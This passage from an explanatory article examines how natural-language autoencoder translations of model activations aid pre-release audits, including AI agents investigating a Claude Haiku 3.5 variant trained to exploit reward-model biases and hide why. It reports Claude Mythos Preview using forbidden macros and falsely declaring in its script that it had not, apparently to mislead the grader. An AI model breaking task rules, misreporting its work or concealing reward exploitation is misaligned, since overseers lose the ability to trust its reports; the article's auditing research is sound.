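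A display could include the first steps by grouping translations by theme and counting repetitions. Confirmation is harder because most people lack the access it requires. Anthropic's staff could search the data behind Opus 4.6, but visitors to Neuronpedia can't search the data behind Llama or Gemma. They may also be unable to combine the site's two tools, because the models Lin lists for the circuit tracer in 2025, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, are not the ones in the NLA viewer.

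Claims about hidden motives remain the hardest to confirm. During checks on Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had not. The script alone shows that the declaration was false. The translations also described the line as a trick to mislead whoever was grading the task. That motive would be important if true, but the script can't confirm it.

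Bazzani and Mossing write that NLAs are now common in pre-release checks, and they cite similar findings about motives in Claude Opus 4.8 and an early Mythos Preview. But published cases can't show how often the method works, because researchers have little reason to write up leads that they couldn't confirm. An article about three confirmed leads would look the same whether auditors had followed 40 leads from translations or only those three. The readers in these cases were also experts, including the method's inventors. They knew that it confabulates and which claims to distrust, so their success is weak evidence about how a recruiter or chatbot user would interpret the same text.

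### AI agents as readers

In another test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did count failures, but the readers were AI agents investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. To win, an agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting flaws in reward models, not just notice the chocolate in its recipes.

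The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They could talk to the model and, depending on the version of the test, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. Claude Opus 4.6 graded their reports. Before that, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its grades agreed with theirs.

Anthropic reports that, without the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, translated the activations throughout the reply, and found the behavior described as a known bias of reward models. An agent can do this easily, but few people would read that many translations for one recipe.

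The result is better evidence than the individual cases because it includes a comparison and a failure rate. Translations helped agents connect an odd behavior to its cause, but did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviors the agents found. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

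The win rate also depended on where the agents looked. The clearest references to reward models tended to appear at the marker that opens the model's turn, and an NLA trained on a later layer did not produce them. Neuronpedia's viewer has a switch for hiding such markers, and a person who used it while investigating a similar model could miss the most informative translation in the conversation.

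Even with an NLA, at least 85% of the investigations failed. The win rates don't show what the agents wrote in those cases, and a confident report of the wrong motive could do more harm than a report that the agent had found nothing. People who commission such an audit would normally read the agent's report and not the translations, so the report would need to show which translations each conclusion came from and whether the agent had confirmed it by another method.
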